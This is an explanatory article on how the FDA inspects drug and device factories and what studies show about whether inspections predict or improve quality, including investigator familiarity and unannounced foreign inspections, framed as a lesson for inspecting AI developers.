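# Do factory inspections make medicines better? The evidence, and what it implies for inspecting AI developers

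## How drug factories are inspected and how quality is measured

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale in the United States and oversees the factories that make them. Its investigators inspect plants at home and abroad for compliance with good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how firms make, test and document medicines. The term in US law is "current good manufacturing practice" (CGMP), because plants have to keep up with technology. Equipment that was among the best 20 years ago may fall short today. A foreign plant that fails an inspection badly can lose access to the American market.

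It is hard to establish whether factory inspections make medicines better. The answer also bears on how much to expect from inspecting frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like the inspections drug regulators have carried out for decades, these would examine a company's people, processes and records rather than test its product.

### Why inspect the process

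A patient cannot tell by look, smell or touch whether a tablet contains the right dose. Manufacturers must test their tablets, but they can test only a very small share of them because testing uses them up. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Suppose one tablet in a thousand is bad, or 2,000 in the batch. A random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance (0.999 to the power of 100) of containing no bad tablets. With 20,000 bad tablets, the sample would still miss all of them 37% of the time. Testing is much better at detecting a fault that affects the whole batch, such as a wrong ingredient.

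So regulators look at how the plant works. If the equipment runs as it should, the staff know their jobs and someone investigates whenever a batch goes wrong, regulators have some reason to trust the tablets that nobody tested. FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) likewise argues that manufacturers' own batch tests need to be backed by inspections and by surveillance after sale.

A drug from a plant that breaks the CGMP rules is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and FDA usually advises patients to keep taking it. An inspection finding is therefore direct evidence of how a plant operates, but only indirect evidence about the medicine.

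### One plant, from selection to re-inspection

Before fiscal 2005, FDA scheduled routine inspections of drug plants largely by the calendar, with domestic plants due every two years. It now ranks domestic and foreign plants by estimated risk. *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (FDA, 2018) describes the scoring model used by CDER, the agency's drug center. The score is based on the time since the last inspection, the compliance records of the plant and its country, the number of patients exposed, the inherent risk of the product, and "hazard signals" such as past recalls and complaints. A plant that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score. FDA works down the list as far as its number of investigators allows.

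Our plant comes up for a surveillance inspection, a routine check of a plant already supplying the market. A complaint or known defect could have prompted a for-cause inspection instead, which is much rarer. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 355 for-cause inspections and 3,377 surveillance inspections in fiscal 2025, for drugs and medical devices combined.

Investigators divide a plant into six systems: quality, facilities and equipment, materials, production, packaging and labeling, and laboratory control. According to slides from FDA (2023), they always assess the quality system and at least two others. An inspection that covers the minimum therefore leaves three systems unexamined.

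Suppose the investigators find that the laboratory discarded failing test results without trying to find out why they failed. They record this on a Form 483, the list of objectionable conditions they give a plant at the end of an inspection. FDA has them read each observation aloud and discuss it with management. The form is not a final decision and the firm does not have to reply, but it has good reason to. In draft guidance, FDA (2026) plans to review in detail any reply that arrives within 15 business days before deciding what to do next, and will not ordinarily delay a warning letter to wait for a later one. A good reply identifies the root cause, assesses the risk from drugs already shipped, commits the firm to corrections by specific dates, and is signed by an executive who controls the budget.

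FDA then puts the inspection into one of three classes, normally within 90 days. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* defines them:

- No action indicated (NAI): the plant is in an acceptable state of compliance.
- Voluntary action indicated (VAI): investigators found objectionable conditions, but FDA leaves the firm to correct them.
- Official action indicated (OAI): the plant is in an unacceptable state of compliance.

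Once FDA classifies a plant as Official Action Indicated (OAI), it may withhold approval of every pending drug application that names the plant, even before any public penalty. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* analyzes nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that needed a factory assessment. Concerns about a factory held up 12% of them, and in more than half of those cases the factory already had a final or provisional OAI classification when the application came in.

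FDA often responds to an OAI with a warning letter, a public notice that the firm has seriously broken the rules and must correct them. It can also choose something milder, such as a meeting with the company's leaders. The agency's 2017 operating plan, quoted in Lachman Consultants' *Transparency for Decision Making Process Coming to an Inspection Near You* (2018), calls for appropriate action within three months of the earlier letter confirming the OAI.

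The heavy penalty for a foreign plant is an import alert. FDA's *Import Alert 66-40* (2026) lets border staff detain drugs from listed firms without examining them, which in effect bans the imports. The alert's full text, FDA's *Detention Without Physical Examination of Drugs* (2026), lets the owner free a single shipment by documenting that the plant has corrected the violation. But if the alert came with a warning letter, FDA generally inspects again before it removes the firm from the list. An OAI classification likewise tends to stand until investigators return and verify the repairs. The government can take a domestic plant to court to seek a seizure, an injunction that may shut the plant, or a criminal conviction.

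In calendar 2025, FDA issued 970 classification letters and met its 90-day goal 96% of the time, according to its *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It also sent more than 125 warning letters to drug manufacturers and added 76 firms to CGMP-related import alerts. It added 21 of those firms through the sequence just described, and the other 55 based on other evidence, such as remote reviews of records it had demanded, firms' failure to provide those records, and laboratory tests of samples.

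### The scale in fiscal 2025

At the end of September 2025, FDA's catalog held 5,953 manufacturing sites, 57% of them in the United States. The total includes 1,704 medical gas sites, which FDA schedules separately from tablet and vial factories. Earlier editions of FDA's report left out medical gas sites, so the total is not comparable with the 4,619 sites that Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic*, gave for the year before.

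FDA carried out 1,248 quality inspections in fiscal 2025, including both surveillance and for-cause visits, up from 972 in fiscal 2024. Foreign partner regulators whose inspections FDA accepts carried out another 61, bringing the total to 1,309, or about 22 for every 100 sites. If FDA spread its visits evenly, which it does not, each site would be inspected every four or five years.

The outcomes were 22% NAI, 60% VAI and 18% OAI, with some variation between regions. The OAI share is hard to reconcile with FDA's public web page, where the agency states that more than 90% of inspections find acceptable compliance. FDA gives no period for that figure and was already using a similar one in 2023, so it may describe earlier years. A higher OAI rate could come from worse plants, stricter investigators or better targeting of the plants most likely to fail, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

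### Four ways inspection could matter

Inspection could detect bad plants, deter neglect, force repairs or disrupt supply. One visit may do all of these, but each effect shows up differently in the data.

If investigators can tell a bad plant from a sound one, then plants with an OAI should go on to produce more defective medicine than plants with an NAI. Checking this requires matching each plant's inspection result to a later measure of quality. But an OAI may itself prompt a recall, which makes the inspection look like a good predictor, or a thorough clean-up, which makes it look like a false alarm. FDA's public *Inspection Classification Database* also leaves out inspections that are still waiting for a final enforcement action, and those probably include some of the worst.

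Deterrence can affect plants even when nobody is inspecting them. A manager may keep honest records because an investigator could turn up, or because FDA publishes inspection results, partly to encourage compliance. Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones is almost useless for measuring this effect, since a strong deterrent would keep both groups in order and the comparison would show no difference. A change in the chance of a visit, or in how much warning a plant gets, would help if it were unrelated to the plant's own condition.

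Forced repair is the most direct of the four. Managers accompany the investigators, and FDA's *Inspections Yield Valuable Results Regardless of Classification* describes them making corrections on the spot. Their written reply to a Form 483 commits them to slower and more expensive ones. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing a plant's complaints, product tests or share of rejected batches (one of the "quality metrics" that FDA has tried to collect) before and after a visit. They would also need to track similar plants that weren't visited, because a plant inspected after an unusually bad year will often do better the next year anyway.

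Enforcement can also harm patients by reducing the supply of medicine. A plant that stops a production line to rebuild it ships nothing from that line in the meantime, and an import ban cuts off supply at once. The remaining medicine could be better on average while some patients go without, which is why FDA weighs the risk of shortage when it decides what action to take. To show this effect, researchers need records of output and shortages around each enforcement action, along with data on plants in similar condition that faced no action. The output records have gaps. Firms must report each year how much of every drug they make, but in October 2025 FDA notified 9,571 registrants that they had not reported for 2024.

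### What each measure of quality misses

No one routinely measures the quality of the medicines in American pharmacies, so researchers use substitutes, and inspection results are a weak one. The former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3*, describes the form as a one-time, temporary marker. An excellent firm can receive one for a single mistake or for a misunderstanding that its reply clears up.

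Recalls are the most common measure of quality. A recall is the removal or correction of a marketed product, and the firm usually makes that decision itself. FDA can request a drug recall, warn the public or seize the product, but it cannot force the firm to act. A plant that looks hard for faults and reports them may therefore have more recalls than one that never looks. Recalls also have many causes besides poor manufacturing practice, so a study that counts every recall includes many that reflect something else. *FDA Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, a trade summary of FDA's fiscal 2024 figures, puts the share of recalls tied to CGMP deficiencies at about 24%, down from about 50% over the four preceding years.

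Defect reports capture only the problems that someone notices. In fiscal 2025, FDA received 12,276 voluntary reports of quality problems from patients, clinicians and others. Biological medicines accounted for 45% of the products named, although FDA's product catalog contains only 422 licenses for them. Only 2.5% were products sold without an approved application, which have 141,664 listings. Quality is unlikely to differ by nearly that much between the two groups. Device problems were the most common complaint, and a patient can see when an injector jams.

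Serious adverse event reports come closer to measuring what people care about, because they record deaths, hospitalizations, disabilities and similar harms in people who took a drug. But they can include harms the drug didn't cause, as well as known side effects of a properly made drug. They probably also often miss harms caused by poor manufacturing. If a blood-pressure tablet contains too little of its active ingredient, the patient's blood pressure stays high, and both patient and doctor are likely to blame the disease.

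Low prices are a large cause of drug shortages, though not the only one. Califf argues that cheaper drugs are more likely to run short because prices for older generics often fall below the full cost of making and distributing them safely. A manufacturer that is losing money may skimp on quality or drop the product. This complicates any study of enforcement, because low prices can cause both the failed inspection and the shortage. A shortage that follows an OAI might have happened without it.

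Laboratory tests of products bought on the market avoid most of these problems because they measure the medicine itself and don't depend on complaints, but their coverage is limited. FDA's latest quality report describes two such studies. One measured benzene, a carcinogen, in 189 aerosol products such as sunscreens and antiperspirants, and found average levels well below the usual limit of 2 parts per million. The other tested just over 160 cough, cold and allergy products for two toxic solvents, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, after contaminated syrups had killed children abroad. It found no sample above the safety limit. These results are reassuring about those contaminants in the products tested, but the samples came from a market with more than 140,000 non-application listings, and a test for benzene doesn't show whether a product contains the right dose.

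### Why inspected plants can look worse

Even with a perfect measure of defects, comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones could give the wrong answer, because FDA deliberately inspects the plants it trusts least. This is a selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the inspected plants differ from the others.

An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 plants are risky and 800 are sound. Without inspection, 20% of the risky plants and 5% of the sound ones have a serious defect in a given year. Inspection cuts both rates by two-fifths, to 12% and 3%. The regulator can make 250 visits, and makes 150 of them to risky plants.

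| | Risky plants | Plants with a defect | Sound plants | Plants with a defect | Overall defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 150 | 18 | 100 | 3 | 21 of 250, or 8.4% |
| Not inspected | 50 | 10 | 700 | 35 | 45 of 750, or 6.0% |

Inspection has prevented 14 defects, cutting the total from 80 to 66. Yet the inspected plants have a defect rate 40% higher than the others, so somebody who saw only the last column might conclude that inspection does harm. If inspectors favoured risky plants less, with 100 visits to risky plants and 150 to sound ones, the expected defect rates would be 6.6% for inspected plants and 7.0% for the others. Inspection would then look nearly useless, although the true effect of an inspection is the same in both cases.

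In the example, comparing risky plants only with other risky plants recovers the full two-fifths effect. In practice, a researcher has to reconstruct what FDA knew when it chose which plants to inspect, and FDA's manual lists the factors in its model but not their weights. Several of those factors, including past recalls and complaints, are also what a researcher would use to measure the result. A plant with persistent problems will therefore tend to have both more inspections and more recalls, whether or not the inspections do any good. For-cause inspections make this worse because FDA carries them out in response to trouble.

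Enforcement can also make quality look better than it is. FDA takes plants with a confirmed OAI, and plants on import alert, off its routine inspection list. A banned plant that ships nothing to the United States will soon have no American recalls or complaints either, and a researcher who keeps it in the data could mistake their absence for improvement.

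## Whether inspection results predict recalls: the medical device study

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested whether inspection results at medical device plants predict later recalls. FDA grades these plants on the same scale as drug plants. The researchers linked 4,767 inspections to 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006.

A bad grade predicted more recalls only when the investigator had never visited the plant before. Recalls also became more frequent when the same investigator kept coming back, whatever the grade.

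### What the model estimates

The researchers used a Cox model, a standard method in medical research for studying the time until an event such as a death or a relapse. Here the event is a recall, and the model estimates the hazard, the rate at which plants issue recalls at a given moment. A plant can have many recalls (one had 92), so they used a "recurrent-event" version that keeps a plant in the data after its first recall.

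In symbols, a plant's hazard at time t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

The baseline h₀(t) is the same for every plant and can rise or fall over time in any way. The x's are characteristics of the plant, such as its inspection grade, the number of products it makes, its recalls over the past three years and the risk class of its devices. Each β measures how strongly one of these characteristics is associated with recalls. To estimate the β's, the researchers compare each plant that issues a recall with the other plants that could have issued one at the same point but didn't.

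A hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.21 means the recall rate is 21% higher. The plants in the study averaged about 18 recalls per 100 plants a year. From there, a ratio of 1.21 would mean about 22 recalls, and a ratio of 1.57 about 28.

### What the grades predicted

When the investigator was new to the plant, recall risk was 31% lower after a good result than after a bad one, according to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), a reprint of Indiana University's press release. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* includes a version of the model that uses all the records. In that version, the recall hazard is 27% lower after an NAI than after an OAI (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 39%), and 21% lower after a VAI than after an OAI. So the grades separate failing plants from the rest better than they separate good plants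 from middling ones.

The grade also has predictive value beyond a plant's history, since the model already controls for recent recalls. Moving from an NAI to an OAI raises the predicted hazard about as much as eight extra recalls in the previous three years. The pattern also holds for routine surveillance inspections alone, so it doesn't depend on visits prompted by trouble.

FDA sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. Only 80 of the 2,863 recalls were in class I, which covers products that could kill or seriously injure someone. About three-quarters were in class II, and analyzing only those gives nearly the same results. The findings are therefore mostly about recalls of less dangerous products and may not apply to recalls of the most dangerous ones.

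By an investigator's second visit, the grade no longer predicted recalls. In the appendix's figures, each further visit by the same person closes about half of the gap between an NAI plant and an OAI plant. The overall level of risk changed as well:

| Investigator's visit to the plant | Inspections | Share of all inspections | Recall hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | 67% | Baseline |
| Second | 1,285 | 27% | 21% higher |
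| Third | 171 | 4% | 57% higher |

The remaining 114 inspections were fourth or later visits, including one investigator's sixteenth visit to the same plant. The 57% figure is based on 171 of nearly 4,800 inspections. If each return visit raised the hazard by 21%, the hazard at the third visit would be 46% higher than at the first, which is hard to distinguish from 57% with so few inspections. The rise deserves somewhat less confidence than the finding about grades because it comes from a follow-up analysis rather than the study's main test.

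### Complacency and other explanations

Siemsen suggests in the press release that managers who know their investigator may relax their standards. Ball, in a later article for The Conversation, attributes the pattern to inspectors who grow complacent. Either would raise recalls and make the grades less informative, but several other things might do the same.

FDA might send the same investigators back to the plants that worry it most, so the researchers checked for this. After they adjusted for a plant's products and owner, neither its previous grade nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator returned. Plants making devices that need FDA's most demanding form of approval did get more return visits. The main model adjusts for that, but it can't adjust for a supervisor's private worry about a plant. The researchers also compared each investigator's inspections only with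 that investigator's other inspections, and the rise in recalls stayed about the same. The rise is therefore unlikely to come from a few lax investigators making most of the return visits.

The extra recalls could also be a sign of good inspection, because familiar investigators may know where to look and find more faults, leading firms to recall more products. The appendix provides some evidence against this, since familiar investigators gave OAIs about as often as new ones. But the estimate is imprecise, and is compatible with each extra visit lowering the odds of an OAI by 18% or raising them by 27%. The rise in recalls was also steeper at plants with an NAI or VAI than at plants with an OAI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if investigators were prompting recalls by finding faults. This isn't conclusive either, because a firm that promptly recalls a bad product may earn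 a milder grade.

Plants may also learn what their investigator cares about. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Before any adjustments, inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning inspectors. Jin and Lee ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors become lenient with the businesses they oversee. Part of the explanation was that restaurants focused on the rules their inspector tended to enforce. A device plant could do the same, and its investigator might work as hard as ever and keep finding the usual items in order while things he or she rarely checked got worse.

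One result in the appendix is hard to explain by familiarity alone. In 1,147 of the 1,570 return visits, the same investigator had also made the plant's previous inspection. In the other 423, someone else had inspected the plant in between. The recall hazard rose by about a fifth with each consecutive return, but after returns that followed a gap it was about 40% lower than after first visits. An investigator who comes back after a gap still knows the plant. Perhaps the visit in between keeps everyone alert, but that doesn't explain why a returning investigator should do so much better than one who has never inspected the plant. Differences this large usually have a more mundane cause, and the plants with gaps probably differ from the others in some way that the model doesn't account for.

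### A hundred fewer recalls a year

Ball and colleagues proposed that FDA either never send the same investigator to a plant twice (rotation) or never send the same one twice in a row (sequencing). They projected that rotation would prevent about 100 device recalls a year, or 20% of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), the journal publisher's press release, repeats these figures, which work out to about $8,000 per recall avoided.

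The visit counts allow a rough check of the 20% figure. The check assumes that recalls would be equally common after every inspection if familiarity had no effect, and that all third and later visits carry 57% extra risk. Those visits make up 6% of inspections. Second visits make up 27% and carry 21% extra risk. Familiarity then accounts for about 8% of recalls, or 34 a year at the study's average of 409. The true figure could be higher if recalls are concentrated at plants with many return visits. Plants with more past recalls did tend to have slightly more return visits, but 20% still looks optimistic.

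The projection is also right only if familiarity causes the extra recalls. If plants with hidden problems simply get more return visits, sending someone new won't help. And if the appendix's estimates were causal, FDA should prefer investigators who return after a gap, since their visits are associated with the fewest recalls. Rotation would forbid those returns, while sequencing would allow them, yet the researchers found that rotation had the larger benefit.

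It is also unclear whether fewer recalls would be an improvement. Firms decide on nearly all recalls themselves, which weakens Ball's argument that recalls are a good measure of quality because they are "hard to manipulate". In one of Ball's other studies, described in The Conversation, managers were less likely to recall a device if they expected doctors to spot the defect before using it. A firm might also be more willing to admit a fault to an investigator it knows and trusts. If so, rotating investigators could reduce recalls by making firms less candid.

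Staffing could also be an obstacle. Ball thought FDA had enough investigators to avoid repeat visits over a normal career, but the study's data end in 2006. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the loss of experienced drug investigators was already affecting FDA's ability to meet its inspection goals. Even so, alternating investigators is cheap enough to be worth trying on weak evidence. FDA could assign new investigators to a random half of plants and compare defects between the two halves.

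### Forecasting recalls and preventing them

FDA had inspected every plant in the comparison, so the study can show that plants with different inspection grades later differed in their recalls, but not what would have happened without an inspection.

Suppose that 100 plants with an OAI have 20 recalls over the next year and 100 plants with an NAI have 14, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.7 and is close to the gap in the study. Inspections could have had any of three effects on the OAI plants and left the same ratio. Without the inspections, those plants might still have had 20 recalls, in which case the inspections predicted recalls and prevented none. They might have had 30, in which case the repairs that FDA demanded prevented 10. Or they might have had 15, in which case the inspections led to five more recalls by exposing faults in products already on sale.

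The last case is realistic. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, a study of FDA's drug inspections, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson note that the most common consequence of an OAI is a voluntary recall.

Thorough repairs, by contrast, can make an accurate grade look like a false alarm by preventing the recalls it predicted. This doesn't explain the second-visit result, because total recalls rose. They should have fallen if familiar investigators were especially good at getting problems fixed.

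To measure the effect of inspection, researchers need inspections to be assigned at random or nearly at random. Ball and colleagues cite a 2012 workplace safety study by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, in which randomized government inspections reduced injuries without detectable job losses. For drug plants, *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* uses a statistical substitute for random assignment, but it examines shortages rather than recalls.

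### What carries over to drug plants

The basic finding, that a plant graded OAI has worse prospects, probably holds for drug plants too. The agency and the grading scale are the same, and many of the faults are similar. The appendix reproduces findings from device inspections that a drug investigator would recognize, such as a test method that the firm had never properly validated and weak checks on suppliers.

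But device investigators also examine how a firm designs its products. One of the reproduced findings, for example, concerns a risk file that the firm had failed to update. Drug manufacturing inspections don't cover design in that sense. Since a design fault, such as a software bug in a pacemaker, can lead to a device recall, some of the predictive power in the device study may come from examining design.

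In the device data, 45% of inspection results were NAI, 39% VAI and 16% OAI. For drug plants in fiscal 2025, the shares were 22%, 60% and 18%. If NAI and VAI plants are as hard to tell apart in drugs as they were in devices, the grade does little to distinguish among the four-fifths of inspected drug plants that receive one or the other.

Nobody appears to have repeated the familiarity test on drug plants. Macher and colleagues come closest. They studied 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003, but their outcome was the inspection grade, not product quality. The grade depended heavily on who made the visit. About 18% of the investigators they could assess differed measurably from the average, and an inspection by one of them raised the chance of an OAI by 17 percentage points on average, and by 44 points for the most extreme investigator. Because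 the grade varies this much between investigators, it will be a weaker guide to the condition of the plant.

An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was also 20 percentage points more likely to give an OAI than one who had done five. Inspections from the year before that generally made no difference. This result is consistent with the device study, which found that experience at *other* plants had almost no relation to recalls, but it suggests that a rotation policy should keep investigators inspecting often. Macher and colleagues also report that FDA already tried to vary which investigators it sent to which drug plants, so familiarity may be less of a problem at those plants.

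The most direct evidence on drug recalls comes from FDA's *Fiscal Year 2022 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2023). FDA scores each plant from 0 to 10 based on its inspection grades over the previous ten years. Plants with more than one recall event in fiscal 2022 had a median score of 4.96, compared with 7.00 for the rest. This fits the device result but is much weaker evidence. FDA did not adjust for the number of products a plant makes, which strongly predicted recalls in the device study. The ten-year record may also include inspections that followed a recall. Two incidents involving storage temperatures led to 230 of that year's 912 recalls, which suggests that many recalls have little to do with what an investigator sees on the production line.

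One drug study does try to measure whether inspections improve quality. In *The More Monitoring, the Better Quality?*, Wu and Wang (2021) examined routine inspections of American plants that make generic drugs. According to the summary in *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (Kosmas and Ergun, 2023), more frequent inspections improved quality, with diminishing returns. Recalls fell most at plants that FDA had previously inspected less than once every two years. Wu and Wang warn that a high-risk plant may close rather than pay for the repairs it needs, which would also reduce its recalls.

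## Overseas plants, advance notice and patient harm

An inspection grade is informative only if investigators see the plant in its usual state. For decades, they were much more likely to do so in the United States than abroad, because FDA normally arrived at American plants unannounced but gave foreign plants weeks or months of notice, which they could use to correct problems. A GAO official told lawmakers that the notice could be as long as 12 weeks, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

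This mattered more as production moved overseas. In the early 2000s about 15% of the plants making generic drugs for the American market were abroad, and by 2020 more than 80% were, according to *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages* (Galdin, 2024).

FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, a set of slides by an FDA inspection official, lists visas, travel, access to the plant, staff safety, translators and the high cost of a foreign trip. Foreign inspections also differed in other ways. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) notes that most inspections had a single investigator, who generally relied on the plant for an interpreter when abroad. Foreign plants had no equivalent of the old two-year inspection schedule for domestic plants. GAO found that only about 20% of foreign inspections in 1998 were routine surveillance.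 Most of the others took place because a company had applied to sell a new drug.

### The first trial in India

FDA first tried surprise visits abroad in 2014, in India. The main public account is by the journalist Katherine Eban (2019). She writes that FDA chose Altaf Lal to run its India office in 2013, a month after Ranbaxy, then the country's largest drug company, pleaded guilty to seven felonies over falsified quality data. Lal found that drug companies were arranging the investigators' local travel. Hotel staff passed on the investigators' itineraries, and executives at different companies shared information in a WhatsApp group. Some plants had written instructions telling employees to create false records before an inspection.

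Lal proposed giving plants little or no notice and having FDA make its own travel arrangements, and headquarters agreed in December 2013. The first surprise visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, was due on a Monday in January 2014. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal feared that the date had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday. The two investigators found dozens of laboratory workers backdating forms for training, cleaning and tests. They also found a notebook listing the documents the workers still had to forge, so the records might have looked complete by Monday. At another company's plant, investigators found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

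During the trial, the share of Indian inspections classified as OAI rose by almost 60%. FDA stopped the trial in July 2015 and went back to giving notice. When a journalist later asked why, a spokesperson replied only that FDA had evaluated the trial and decided to discontinue it. Eban points to political pressure to approve more cheap generics, but FDA has never confirmed this.

The forged records are strong evidence that some plants used the notice to deceive FDA, but the 60% figure is weaker evidence of how common that was. After the Ranbaxy case, investigators had good reason to look harder at Indian plants whether or not they gave notice. The trial also began at a plant already responsible for glass fragments in millions of cholesterol tablets. FDA changed both the notice and the travel arrangements at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

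### The second trial and the 2025 expansion

Congress later directed FDA to try again, and the agency began a new pilot in India in March 2022. The pilot reached China in July 2023, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). COVID-19 restrictions had delayed the start there, and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security slowed it further.

This trial has a better design. FDA planned about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across the two countries. Plants get at most 72 hours' notice of an unannounced inspection, and sometimes less than an hour, but at least eight weeks' notice of an announced one. FDA is recording the violations investigators find and the time and money each kind of inspection takes.

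Surprise inspections caused fewer practical problems than FDA might have feared. In the first phase in India, investigators twice found another country's regulator already at the plant, which caused no difficulty. Two other visits failed because one plant had gone out of business and staff at the other, which was on import alert, told the investigators it wasn't ready. Both times, FDA sent the team to a different plant the next day.

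Progress has been slow, partly because FDA decided for safety reasons to send two investigators on each unannounced visit. By May 2024 it had started 114 pilot inspections in India (94 unannounced) and 28 in China (16 unannounced). In October 2025 the pilot was about 61% complete and the evaluation was still under way, according to Sweeney.

In May 2025, without waiting for the result, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants. The announcement came a day after President Trump signed an executive order calling for stronger foreign inspections (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). In it, Commissioner Martin Makary said foreign companies had long enjoyed a "double standard". The agency also promised clearer rules on investigators refusing hotels and transport arranged by the companies they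 inspect. Lal had tried to stop such arrangements more than a decade earlier.

Miller and Zeta's *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* reports the change at FDA's two foreign offices. In India, the unannounced share rose from 47% of 139 inspections in fiscal 2025 to 87% of 76 in the part of fiscal 2026 for which data were available. In China, it rose from 19% of 192 inspections to 61% of 114. These percentages imply about 65 unannounced visits in India in all of fiscal 2025 and 66 in part of fiscal 2026, so much of the rise in India's percentage came from making fewer announced visits. In China, the number of unannounced visits roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

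The expansion may make the pilot harder to finish, because the pilot needs about 250 announced inspections for comparison and FDA is now cutting back on those.

### A 250% increase in the odds

The best available estimate of the effect of advance notice comes from outside FDA. *Preannounced Regulatory Inspections*, a 2025 working paper by Wright, Gray, Ball and Noh, uses data from the second Indian trial. George Ball, who also led the device study, summarized it in his 2025 *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*. By his account, the paper compares announced inspections of Indian plants before the trial with unannounced inspections of the same plants during it, and the odds of an OAI were nearly 250% higher when inspections were unannounced.

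A 250% increase multiplies the odds of an OAI by 3.5, not its probability. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), so the change in probability depends on the starting probability. The starting probabilities below are hypothetical.

| Chance of an OAI with notice | Odds with notice | Odds without notice | Chance of an OAI without notice |
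|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.184 | 16% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.389 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.875 | 47% |

If 10 out of 100 plants would get an OAI with notice, 28 would get one without it. On these numbers, announced visits miss nearly two-thirds of the plants that would fail a surprise visit. With the 60% rise from the first trial, the number of plants getting an OAI would go from 10 to only 16.

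On these figures, unannounced inspections look worthwhile even if each needs two investigators instead of one. Suppose FDA can spare 100 investigators for one trip each. If they work alone and give notice, they would visit 100 plants and find 10 that deserve an OAI. If they work in pairs without notice, they would visit 50 plants and find 14. The advantage disappears if surprise less than doubles the chance of an OAI, as in the first trial. Sending pairs would also leave the other 50 plants waiting for a visit.

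### How much of the gap is due to notice

Comparing each plant with itself controls for differences between plants that stay the same over time, such as their products or location, but not for the many things that changed between the two visits.

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. FDA made 305 inspections in India in fiscal 2019 and only 9 in fiscal 2021, so many plants in the pilot had probably gone longer than usual without a visit, and some may have let their standards slip. If they did, a surprise inspection in 2022 would find more wrong than an announced one in 2019 even if advance notice made no difference.

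The OAI rate can change a lot without any change in notice. According to GAO, the OAI share of FDA inspections worldwide rose from 13% in fiscal 2019 to 30% in fiscal 2021, an increase in the odds of almost 190%. FDA documents suggest that this may reflect a larger share of for-cause visits, in which inspectors are more likely to find deficiencies. The number of OAIs didn't rise, and by fiscal 2023 the share was back near its old level. The pilot covers routine surveillance, so for-cause visits shouldn't have inflated its results in the same way, but a before-and-after comparison that spans those years still needs a control group.

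The natural control group is the pilot's own announced inspections, which took place in the same years, but there had been only 20 of those in India by May 2024. If 10% of them ended in an OAI, that would be two plants, far too few for a useful comparison.

The way FDA chooses plants could also exaggerate the gap between surprise and announced inspections. Once a plant has a confirmed OAI, FDA takes it off the routine inspection list, so the plants that remain have mostly passed their last visit. Suppose notice has no effect and every plant has a 20% chance of an OAI at every inspection. Researchers who compared each plant's last announced visit with its surprise visit would find an OAI rate of zero before the pilot and 20% during it. The real distortion must be smaller, because plants return to the list after they make repairs and researchers can use several earlier visits per plant. The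 filtering is also imperfect, since the pilot included at least one plant on import alert.

The inspection teams changed as well. Two investigators can examine more of a plant than one can. FDA also expected its foreign drug cadre, a small group that specializes in inspections abroad, to make most of the pilot's visits. Macher and colleagues found that the choice of investigator strongly affected the grade in earlier drug inspections, which suggests that using the cadre could matter a lot.

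The true effect of notice is therefore probably smaller than 250%, though it is unlikely to be zero. The OAI rate also rose in the first trial, years before the pandemic, and the workers backdating forms on a Sunday show directly how notice can hide a plant's condition. A higher OAI rate in surprise inspections means that FDA is detecting more problems, but does not by itself show whether the medicines got better or worse.

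### More reported harm from Indian generics

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh et al., 2025) compares reports of serious adverse events for generic drugs made in India and in the United States to look for differences in harm to patients. Its authors include all four people who wrote the working paper.

The researchers first had to find out which factory made each drug. FDA treats this information as confidential and won't release it under freedom of information law, so they used a database of drug labels, many of which contain an identifier for the plant. They then used each drug's FDA approval number to link the plant to the agency's adverse event reports.

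The researchers then compared drugs only if they had the same active ingredient, dosage form and route into the body. A cancer injection draws more reports of hospitalization than an allergy tablet because the patients are sicker, so a simple comparison of Indian and American drugs would partly measure which drugs each country makes. Matching left 2,443 drugs, of which 1,284 came from emerging economies, mostly India (93%), and 1,159 from advanced economies, mostly the United States, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*.

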